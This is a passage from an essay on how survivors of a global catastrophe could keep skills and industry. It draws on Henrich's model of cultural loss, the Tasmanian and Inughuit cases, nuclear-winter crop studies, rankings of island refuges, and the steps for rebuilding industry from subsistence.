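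A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Among a thousand learners, the best may surpass the expert they copied, so average skill can rise even though most of them copied badly. In a group of twenty, perhaps nobody matches the expert, and the next generation has a worse example to follow.

The model uses three quantities:

- *N* is the number of people who learn the skill and can learn it from one another.
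- α is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert.
- β is how widely the learners' results vary.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In a group of *N* people, the best practitioner is then about β ln *N* better than the average. The typical learner falls α short of that practitioner, but the long tail of good results lifts the learners' average by 0.577β. Adding these together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

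change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

critical *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to keep. A community needs about 620 learners to keep a skill with a ratio of 7, and about 4,550 for a ratio of 9. Each additional point multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. A skill is easier to keep when learners' results vary, because if they all make the same mistakes, nobody improves on the expert.

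The number of learners is much smaller than the head count. For Tasmania, Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excludes children, and halves the rest because men and women did different work, which leaves about 1,000 learners. If a quarter of survivors were learners, as in his estimate, 620 learners would mean about 2,500 people, and 4,550 would mean about 18,000. Rodriguez's range for genetic diversity was only 100 to 1,000 people.

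The same assumption gives the hardest skill that populations of different sizes could maintain:

| People in regular contact | Learners | Highest α/β they can maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 8.4 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 10.7 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 12.8 |

The table shows how much survivors would gain from contact between groups. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 isolated groups, each group would be in the second row, but if they could all learn from one another, they would be in the last row. Survivors couldn't use the table to work out which crafts they risked losing, because nobody has measured α/β for crafts such as smelting iron or grinding lenses.

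A community can lose difficult skills while it gets better at easy ones. For a skill with an α/β of 8, the critical number of learners is about 1,670. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, people would get steadily worse at that skill but keep improving slowly at one with an α/β of 7. The decline ends when they reach a simpler version they can pass on, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

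### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, several kinds of net and spears with multiple prongs.

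The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once made some things they later gave up. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks they came from the stomachs of seals rather than from fishing. Stone tools became finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that easier skills can keep improving.

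Henrich doubts that the climate made the missing tools useless. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, and its people had bows, fishing nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger populations to the north.

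Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute Henrich's account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that archaeologists can show Tasmanians stopped making only one kind of artefact, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make and, on Henrich's theory, should have been lost before bone points.

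In a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the details of Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case. But they suggested judging bone tools together with whatever people used them for. Some were probably used to make warm clothing, which is much more complicated than a sharpened bone.

Vaesen and colleagues make the stronger case about proven losses. Henrich acknowledges that many of the other tools may never have existed in Tasmania. Isolation could still explain why they were missing, since inventions from the mainland couldn't cross the strait. But missing out on outside inventions is less dangerous for a community than forgetting how to make the tools it already has.

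### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwestern Greenland are a clearer case of forgetting. Explorers who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Inughuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without these, they couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in nearby streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm.

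In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks and other tools. Families customarily buried the dead with their belongings, so there were no old kayaks to copy. The survivors remembered that kayaks existed but couldn't build one, and their numbers fell.

In the 1860s, a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led a small group of Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada to the area. The migrants reintroduced the lost tools, which the Inughuit adopted immediately, and the population began to grow. For decades afterwards, Inughuit kayaks looked like the broad ones from Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland. *Living on the Edge* (LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent, 2016) reports that a century after the migrants arrived, about 38% of the Inughuit could trace some ancestry to them.

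The cause and timing of the loss are less certain than this account suggests. Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* describes the cause as unknown. According to *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015), radiocarbon dates for a kayak found in 1921 suggest that people in the area used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period, whereas researchers had thought that kayaks disappeared before 1800.

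If an epidemic did cause the loss, the slow build-up of copying errors that Henrich describes contributed little to it. The disease killed the people who could teach the skills, and the examples buried with them could no longer be copied. A pandemic released by an AI could kill teachers just as suddenly, but it would leave their boats, tools and workshops behind. It is also encouraging that a few families who still had the skills restored them to everyone, though this happened only after about 40 years and required a journey of several years.

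### Comparing toolkits across societies

Single cases can't show whether larger populations generally have more technology. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

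The larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula (about 275,000 compared with 1,100) and between five and six times as many kinds of tools (71 compared with 13). If the same pattern held for survivors, the number of kinds of tools would fall by a much smaller factor than the population. But ten societies is a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the Pacific data don't support Henrich's model.

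Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two favoured population size. One was the Pacific comparison. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 small societies and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. In four of the other six, toolkits varied only with the risk that the food supply would fail, and tended to be more elaborate where mistakes were more dangerous.

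Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the unfavourable studies reused the same or very similar data, and that one contained no real test. They also objected to using census figures to measure *N*, because a band of 200 people who regularly meet their neighbours can learn from thousands. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a study finds no effect, the theory's defenders can say that the researchers counted the wrong people.

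According to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, some findings suggest that population size predicts toolkits better in food-producing societies than among hunter-gatherers. Most survivors of an AI catastrophe would have to farm, so this more favourable evidence may be more relevant to them. Larger societies also have more specialists, which could also explain the pattern, and Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither favourable study separated the effect of specialists from the one Henrich proposed. Survivors would have a reason to stay in contact under either explanation.

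### Experiments with small groups

Researchers can control group size in experiments, but not in historical cases. In one of the best-known experiments, in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male college students play a computer game in groups of 2 to 16. Each group saw how to make a simple tool that earned a little and a complex tool that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Henrich and colleagues, who include Derex, report that small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one.

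Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had actually performed worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data at more than one level and must match their conclusions to the level they choose. This matters for survivors because a village can have a good blacksmith even if most of its blacksmiths are bad.

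Other experiments also gave mixed results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups did better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. The planes flew farther over successive rounds when people learned from one earlier participant, but not when they learned from two or four. The extra examples may have been too much to remember.

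These tasks take minutes and the groups are tiny, so the results can't give a minimum size for a real community. But the paper plane results suggest that more teachers won't help much if an apprentice has no time to work out which one to follow.

### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues' most important theoretical objection is to Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. They argue that children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. Simulations showed no link between population size and skill when learners copied only their parents or did whatever most people did. When learners copied people at random, a link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes.

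Henrich had already considered parents. If people copy the best practitioner a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

change in skill = *p* × [−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number stays the same. This version optimistically assumes that copying from parents loses no skill on average. If children also fell short of their parents, a community would need more learners.

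Henrich and colleagues add that people often learn a skill twice, first from a parent in childhood and later from somebody better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say that a parent taught them their skills, but boys learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. This pattern seems to hold for any craft in which some people are visibly better than others, and it would suit survivors who had strong reasons to find the best local farmer.

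Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a decline in skill would make people abandon a tool, since they could practise more. If a disease killed some of a fishing community and its nets then caught 90 fish a day instead of 100, the remaining people might have plenty to eat and no reason to give up the nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools stop working altogether when one part is missing. Archers who have forgotten how to make bowstrings, for example, can't make a working bow.

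Each side is right about some tools. A badly knotted net still catches fish, but a pump with a loose piston may raise no water. Most industrial machines are more like the pump, because one badly made part can stop them from working.

Later models suggest that the relationship between population size and technology may be more complicated than Henrich's formula. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models people who combine existing inventions to make new ones, and finds that small changes in population can have disproportionately large effects on the number of tools. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that the effective population can be far smaller than the actual one when many people learn from one person. A town of 5,000 with only one metalwork teacher might therefore lose the skill more easily than its size suggests.

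### Educated people who starved

Some survivors would have to learn skills that were new to everyone in their group. Henrich and others use failed expeditions to argue that intelligence and education are poor substitutes for local knowledge.

In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath describe Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia from south to north in 1860. Burke left a base camp at Cooper's Creek with three other men, six pack animals and food for twelve weeks. They reached the northern coast, but one man died on the way back, and the other three arrived at the camp just after their support party had left.

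The local Aboriginal people, the Yantruwanta, had plenty of fish and bread, and often gave the explorers fish. The explorers couldn't work out how to catch their own. They learned to make bread from nardoo, a water fern, but didn't know how to remove its poison. They ate what seemed to be enough and grew steadily weaker. Burke and William Wills died. The Yantruwanta took in the last man, John King, who recovered and lived with them until a search party found him.

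Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 had two ships, three years of food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Yet Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters on the island from 1903, during which he asked the local Netsilik people to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds.

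Boyd and colleagues list some of what Franklin's men would have needed to know. To catch a seal in winter, for example, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, smell whether the seal still used it, and feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then laid a bit of down over the hole and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move. No step is hard to understand, but a starving person would be unlikely to think of them all.

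The expeditions are less conclusive than they look. Inuit groups in the area were small, and more than a hundred men in one place might have gone hungry even with expert hunters. Burke's party was already ill and exhausted when it began to forage. People also tell such stories because they ended badly. Many survivors of an AI catastrophe would have a milder climate, familiar crops and leftover goods. But a city family could still watch a farmer and miss an essential step, as Burke's men did after watching people make nardoo bread.

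### What books and manuals change

Franklin's expedition had a library, but it apparently lacked the books they needed. With a survival handbook like the one Rodriguez searched, Burke and Wills might have learned that nardoo needed special preparation.

In Henrich's model, each generation copies the best living practitioner, so losses build up. A book lets every generation start from the same instructions instead. Readers may still do worse than the person who wrote it, but later generations need not do worse than the first readers. Writing could therefore prevent a gradual decline even in a village too small to maintain the skill by example.

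Written instructions work less well for knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Suppose a manual tells a beginner to heat a steel blade until it is cherry red, cool it quickly in oil, then warm it gently until the surface turns the colour of straw. The beginner has to judge these colours, and cherry red looks different in sunlight and in a dark workshop. The blade stays soft if the steel is too cool when it goes into the oil, and may crack if it is too hot. An experienced smith could show the beginner the right colour in seconds.

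Wasielewski asked groups to build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay. Groups that watched other people building improved from one round to the next, but groups that saw only the finished devices did not. A beginner may similarly learn very little about how to make a machine by looking at an abandoned one.

Experts can learn much more from an object. Weavers in the Pacific kingdom of Tonga had lost a technique that impressed Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century. Henrich and colleagues report that skilled weavers have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. These weavers had to recover one method rather than the whole craft. A mechanic with a manual for an unfamiliar engine would be in much the same position.

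Even an expert may leave out something essential. Henrich and McElreath point out that people often follow inherited techniques without knowing why they work. A cook who always rinses a poisonous seed twice might not think to mention it, or might describe it as a custom. Video would capture more of these details, but survivors could watch it only as long as they kept a screen and its power supply working.

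Books are also useful only to people who can read and understand them. Parents who spend every daylight hour growing food may not teach their children to read, and an engineering textbook is useless to someone who can't follow its mathematics. Survivors would learn the most from a library while people who understood the books were still alive to demonstrate the methods in them.

### The trades behind a sewing needle

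Most industrial products depend on many people who each know only part of the process. Even a steel sewing needle made from raw materials requires a long chain of work:

| Work | Who has to know how | What they need from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Find and dig iron ore | Miners | Picks, timber props, carts |
| Turn wood into charcoal | Charcoal burners | Axes, managed woodland |
| Smelt the ore and make steel | Furnace workers | Heat-resistant bricks, bellows, limestone |
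| Pull the steel into thin wire | Wire drawers | Plates with smooth holes, harder than the wire |
| Cut the wire, grind a point and punch an eye | Needle makers | Files, grindstones, very fine punches |
| Heat, cool and reheat the needle | Hardeners | A steady fire, oil |
| Polish it so that it slides through cloth | Polishers | Fine grit, leather |

The right-hand column adds more trades, such as brickmaking, toolmaking and tanning, and farmers have to feed all of these workers. One person could learn several of these jobs, but would have less time to become good at each.

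Survivors could avoid most of this work for a long time. They would find sewing needles in nearly every house, and a patient person with a file could make more from leftover steel. Piano wire contains enough carbon to harden well, while ordinary fencing wire usually doesn't, and survivors could learn this from a manual. If steel ran out, people could carve needles from bone, as the Central Inuit did to sew waterproof boots, but hypodermic needles and ball bearings have no such substitute.

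A long chain of trades is vulnerable because losing any one of them breaks it. Suppose a product needs ten trades, and each independently has a 95% chance of being passed on in each generation. The chance that all ten survive is about 60% after one generation (0.95¹⁰) and about 21% after three. Survivors would therefore need apprentices in every trade, as well as a specialist to teach them.

Specialisation has two opposite effects in Henrich's model. A full-time smith gets far more practice than a farmer who works iron occasionally, so smiths may copy one another more accurately, which lowers α. But fewer people learn the craft, which lowers *N*. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* reaches a similar conclusion about guilds, which are groups of specialists whose knowledge the rest of the population doesn't share. Guilds may let a society have more kinds of tools, but they also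 make it more likely to lose them.

A village of 1,000 might have only three smiths, and one fire or epidemic could kill them all. Historically, villages with very few smiths have kept the craft because they could get a new smith from elsewhere. Survivors could do the same if each smith trained an apprentice from a neighbouring village. The smith's village would lose some labour and the apprentice's family would lose a worker at harvest, so both villages would need food to spare.

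## Where survivors could feed themselves

A village can spare an apprentice or a full-time smith only if its farmers grow more than they eat. After a catastrophe, that would depend largely on where the village was. It would need soil that produces food without imported fertiliser, fresh water that doesn't rely on electric pumps, and a climate mild enough that a cold year would shorten the growing season but not end it. It should be far from military targets and from the routes that spread disease. It would also need neighbours to trade with, but the places that best meet the other conditions tend to have few.

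Many countries can't feed themselves even in normal times. New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson cite a study in which only 66 of 164 countries were self-sufficient in food. In *No Place to Hide?* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on how different regions would cope with nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, infrastructure failure and pandemics. They found no region that would cope well with all of them. Australia came closest, but they warn that many of the relevant papers were written by a small group of researchers who concentrated on Australia and New Zealand.

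### How nuclear winter would ruin harvests

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war. Burning cities would send up soot. Rain would soon wash it out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reached the stratosphere would be above the rain clouds. It would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise further. Winds would then spread it around the world, and it could block sunlight for years.

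In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimates of what this would do to food supplies. They simulated six amounts of soot in a climate model, then fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into crop and fishery models. With the most soot, the average temperature over farmland falls by almost 15°C within two years. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now.

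The table gives their results for the second year, after people have eaten the stored food. It assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain that normally goes to livestock.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | World food supply compared with 2010 | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 14% more | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 6% less | 926 million |
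| 27 | 250, more powerful | 17% less | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250, more powerful still | 28% less | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 37% less | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 77% less | 5.3 billion |

In the first row, the world has more food than before because people are eating grain that used to feed livestock. Yet 255 million people have no food, mostly because trade has stopped. Even with the normal harvests of 2010, about 5% of people would have gone unfed if people had eaten only food grown in their own country.

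The last column assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. The model leaves out cold-tolerant crops and other changes farmers might make, which could reduce the losses. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could increase them.

Food losses vary widely between countries. In an earlier version of the model, which Boyd and Wilson used, 27 million tonnes of soot reduces food calories by 73% in Russia, 59% in the United States and 30% in France. With 150 million tonnes, each of these countries loses more than 97%, but Australia loses only about 27%. Australia grows mostly wheat, and in the model cooler weather either helps its wheat or does it little harm, so the case for Australia depends heavily on how this model treats wheat.

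Later work supports the overall size of the losses but raises a new doubt about wheat. A separate Penn State model, described by PreventionWeb, gives similar maize losses of 7% after a regional war and 80% after a global one. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew plants in a chamber that imitated the light and cold. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced usable harvests under tropical conditions, but under temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which existing crop models don't allow for. One experiment can't show that Australian wheat would fail, but the risk is a good reason to plant potatoes as well.

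Growing conditions can also differ within a country. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that New Zealand could cool by up to 5°C and lose 8% to 61% of its crop yields. A drop of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest by about 40 days in Canterbury, in the middle of the South Island. In Southland, at the island's southern end, grain might not ripen at all.

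Water supplies could fail too. According to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite, frost would reach so deep into the ground that it could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N, roughly the latitude of Karachi. Villages that get their water from a well or stream would be less affected.

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that people could technically get an adequate diet from foods that need little or no sunlight, if production grew quickly enough. Survivors on a coast could farm seaweed, but making protein from natural gas requires a working chemical industry.

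### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that the world would cool if large amounts of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about how much would get there. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, lists the main unknowns. Modern cities may not burn like the cities of the past. A nuclear blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts new fires. Rain could wash out some of the soot as it rises, but nobody knows how much.

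The committee did no modelling of its own, but the largest war it proposes for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 assumed for the 150 million tonnes in the table. Boyd and Wilson mention an estimate of about 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, with a likely range of 14 to 66 million.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian government scientists usually predict severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, usually doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear arsenal has shaped their judgement. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how a city of concrete and glass would burn. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

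The amount of soot matters most to survivors in the northern farming countries. A French village might still bring in most of its harvest with about 30 million tonnes of soot, but it would have almost nothing with 150 million. In the model, Australia and New Zealand have more food than their people need in both cases.

### How Boyd and Wilson ranked islands

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, scoring each in nine areas related to resilience. According to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), Wilson accepted that smaller islands might well survive, but the aim was to find places from which people could rebuild a large technological society. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland scored highest. They also led a later ranking, *Optimizing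 Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, which combined 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

Covid-19 provided a partial test. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, although islands generally had weaker health systems. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than in normal years. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes research that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges for the first two years, and neither is an island. Having a border that the authorities can close seems to matter more than being an island. They would also have to close it in time, and Global & Disaster Medicine reports that the researchers wanted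 New Zealand to rehearse doing so.

Boyd and Wilson first asked which islands could feed themselves in a nuclear winter. They subtracted the modelled loss from each country's food production per person. They counted an island as able to feed itself if at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained, roughly what a person needs to avoid losing weight. New Zealand, for example, normally produces 9,569 kilocalories per person per day. A 58% loss would leave about 4,000, enough to feed 1.8 times its population.

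Only five of the 38 islands passed in the worst case. The table adds Indonesia for comparison. Peer review later changed some of the figures slightly.

| Island nation | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
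| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None; 44 million too many |

Together the five could feed about 120 million people (1.5% of the world's population), including their own residents. Australia accounts for more than 90% of that total. Hungry people elsewhere would know these countries had food, so Australia and New Zealand would probably have to decide how many refugees to admit.

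Boyd and Wilson then added Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines to the five islands above and compared all eight on 13 factors, including food, energy, manufacturing, education, political stability and defence. Australia's average rank was 2.1, New Zealand's 2.5 and Iceland's 2.8, well ahead of Indonesia's 4.4.

An average like this measures the chance of keeping an industrial society going, not the chance of staying alive. Vanuatu keeps 96% of its food production in the worst case and New Zealand only 42%, but Vanuatu has very little industry to preserve. Some of the measures are also doubtful. For example, the share of people who use the internet is a poor measure of how well people could communicate once the undersea cables and foreign data centres have failed. Jehn and colleagues are less sure about Iceland, which is far enough north to suffer a severe drop in temperature.

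### What the best islands would run short of

New Zealand would have plenty of food. The milk powder it now exports could alone supply about 90% of the calories its people need, even in a severe nuclear winter. But somebody has to collect the milk, dry it and drive it to the towns, and New Zealand imports its refined fuel. Its tractors, power stations and dairies also need parts that nobody in the country can make.

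Boyd and Wilson worry about a slow decline in New Zealand rather than a sudden one. As fuel runs down, deliveries become less reliable, and frightened people may leave the cities, including some who keep the electricity on. Each machine that fails makes others harder to repair. They think the country could end up with something like eighteenth-century farming. They also admit that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade.

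Turchin and Green are more hopeful in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They think New Zealand could possibly stay at about the level of the mid-twentieth century, without an advanced computer industry. The disagreement is mainly about whether people could find substitutes before supplies ran out. Fuel looks manageable with preparation, because farmers could grow canola for biodiesel. New Zealand also makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, and Jehn and colleagues think the phosphorus already in its soil might last for years or decades. Spare parts are a bigger problem, and Boyd and Wilson's fear seems justified unless the country starts stockpiling the ones it can't make.

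Australia has about five times New Zealand's share of world manufactured exports, and it produces more than three times the energy it uses. But it depends on imported fuel and medicines. Its alliance with the United States could also make it a target, and a nuclear explosion high above Australia might damage electrical equipment in New Zealand too. Iceland produces 88% of the energy it uses but has hardly any manufacturing.

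Sunlight could become dangerous when the soot cleared. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the loss of ozone, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet rays. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the largest war in which the ultraviolet index exceeds 35 in the tropics six to ten years later. In summer it passes 45 near the South Pole. Anything above 11 counts as extreme. A farmer whose skin burns in 30 minutes at an index of 11 would burn in less than 10 minutes at 35.

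Some scientists expect serious ozone loss only after the largest nuclear wars, while others expect it even after a regional one. People could limit their exposure to the extra ultraviolet light by covering up or working at dawn and dusk, but crops and animals couldn't. Researchers haven't yet calculated the damage to farming. Whichever view is right, ozone loss weakens the argument for southern and tropical refuges.

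### Small islands and submarines

Turchin and Green also consider much smaller islands. Their ideal refuge is fertile, thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, and home to between 100 and 1,000 people. It has a good harbour and a mountain where people could escape a tsunami. They prefer an island with no airport because planes carry disease, though migrating birds could still bring in flu.

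One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. About 45 people live there, at a scientific station, along with some 3,000 sheep. The weather is cold but mostly above freezing, and no army would have much reason to attack. Kerguelen has no large trees, though, so people without ships could not build any and might never be able to leave.

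Turchin and Green suggest using such an island as a base for a nuclear submarine. The crew could stay underwater through the worst weeks of a war, then come ashore for food and shelter. This would solve the submarine's main weakness, its limited food, if the islanders had enough to share. The islanders would benefit less in the long run, because a hundred sailors and three thousand sheep wouldn't be enough to sustain a society that could train its own doctors.

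### How the best place changes with the catastrophe

Southern islands look best after a nuclear war because the Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states and its oceans would moderate the cold. But an AI choosing the targets could read rankings of likely refuges and aim at Australia's ports and grain stores.

If networks failed but the climate stayed normal, an isolated rich country might do worse than the rural tropics, where many farmers already use little fertiliser. In many tropical areas people can also plant for most of the year and don't need fuel to keep warm. But yields there are often low already, so farmers might have little food to spare for people from the cities. Jehn and colleagues also list some industrial countries that might cope, including Uruguay and Switzerland, which have plenty of hydropower. Older electricity grids have an advantage after a cyberattack because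 staff can run them by hand, as Ukrainian staff did after Russian attacks.

The same tropical villages could be vulnerable in a pandemic if they had regular contact with a city, and African countries generally score poorly on health security.

If the planet became much hotter, survivors would have to keep moving. Turchin and Green imagine an extreme case in which the average temperature rises by about 45°C. They think people might still live on the high plateaus of the Himalayas, or on mountainous islands near the poles, until the heat passed. But the heat might never pass if an AI's industry were causing it.

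The only remaining option would be a refuge that needed nothing from the surface. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) considers how people underground or in space might grow food and deal with waste. Even a well-designed underground refuge would last only as long as its equipment.

### What isolation costs later

Distance helps most in the first months, when disease is spreading, missiles are flying or hungry people are on the move. It might also protect people from some AI-controlled weapons. Turchin and Green suggest that people on an island without robots could outlast a drone army that attacked everyone until its batteries and ammunition ran out.

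The harms of isolation build up more slowly, as supplies run out, crafts disappear and everyone becomes related. Smaller islands might escape worse catastrophes, but Turchin and Green expect their recovery to take longer and fail more often. They think large islands could become centres of rebuilding, because their universities could stay open while people on the continents lived by looting. They guess that if only New Zealand survived, its people's descendants might repopulate the Earth within several centuries.

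The most useful isolation is one that people can end when they choose. A closed port can reopen if somebody still has a ship and knows how to sail it. Polynesians lived on remote islands for many generations without losing the ability to reach other islands by canoe.

Boyd and Wilson suggest that Australia and New Zealand prepare to trade with each other and keep ships to do it. New Zealand could send food or seed in exchange for parts that only Australia could make. But the two countries are close enough that one volcanic eruption or attack could harm both, and Boyd recommends preparing at least two islands in different hemispheres. Those islands would be less likely to fail together, but their survivors would need ocean-going ships to help each other.

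## The steps from subsistence back to industry

Trading spare parts helps only while somebody can still make them. After that, survivors would have to rebuild industry trade by trade, with each trade relying on others for food, heat and tools. Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* is the fullest guide to the order in which they might do this. Rodriguez's draft on long-term recovery summarises his account for a pandemic that leaves buildings and machines standing. Dartnell supervised the draft, so the two sources aren't independent.

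### Spare food, charcoal and metal

The first step is to farm more efficiently. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that 50–80% of people in pre-industrial societies worked in agriculture. Rodriguez thinks survivors who farmed well could approach the level Britain reached after its agricultural revolution, when one farm worker fed five other people. In a community of 600 workers, ignoring children, 120 are free for other work if 80% must farm, and 500 are free if only one in six must.

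Most of the methods require few resources. Wood ash supplies potassium, manure supplies nitrogen and crushed bones supply phosphorus, while rotating crops helps the soil recover. But a family with barely enough food can't risk a field on an untried method, even one that would end its hunger. Survivors would have an advantage over the first farmers, because they could learn from a book or a neighbour which methods work.

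Survivors would next need heat. To make charcoal, they would heat wood with very little air, which drives off water and gases and leaves mostly carbon. Charcoal burns hot enough for a smith to shape iron and, with bellows and a good furnace, to smelt it. The furnace needs heat-resistant bricks, which potters could make by firing bricks in a crude kiln, using those to build a better kiln, and repeating the process.

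Survivors could do without mining for a long time. A smith can heat a spring from an abandoned lorry and hammer it into a hoe without melting it.

### Accurate tools, chemicals and power

Hammered iron is good enough for a plough, but a pump or an engine needs parts that fit closely. People usually make these on a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A long screw, the lead screw, moves the tool along steadily, and any fault in it reappears in whatever the lathe cuts, including the next screw. According to Rodriguez, the first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Survivors who found a good lead screw in an abandoned workshop could skip that process.

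Survivors might not even need the rest of the workshop. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and many others have since done the same. But these people had plenty of food and time.

Chemistry can start with wood. Survivors could bake it in a sealed metal box with a pipe that carries the vapour through cold water. Charcoal stays in the box, and the vapour condenses into a watery liquid and a tar. Distilling the liquid gives acetic acid for pickling food, acetone for explosives and methanol for fuel. The tar yields turpentine, creosote and pitch. Roasting chalk or seashells gives quicklime for mortar, and plant oil mixed with an extract of wood ash makes soap.

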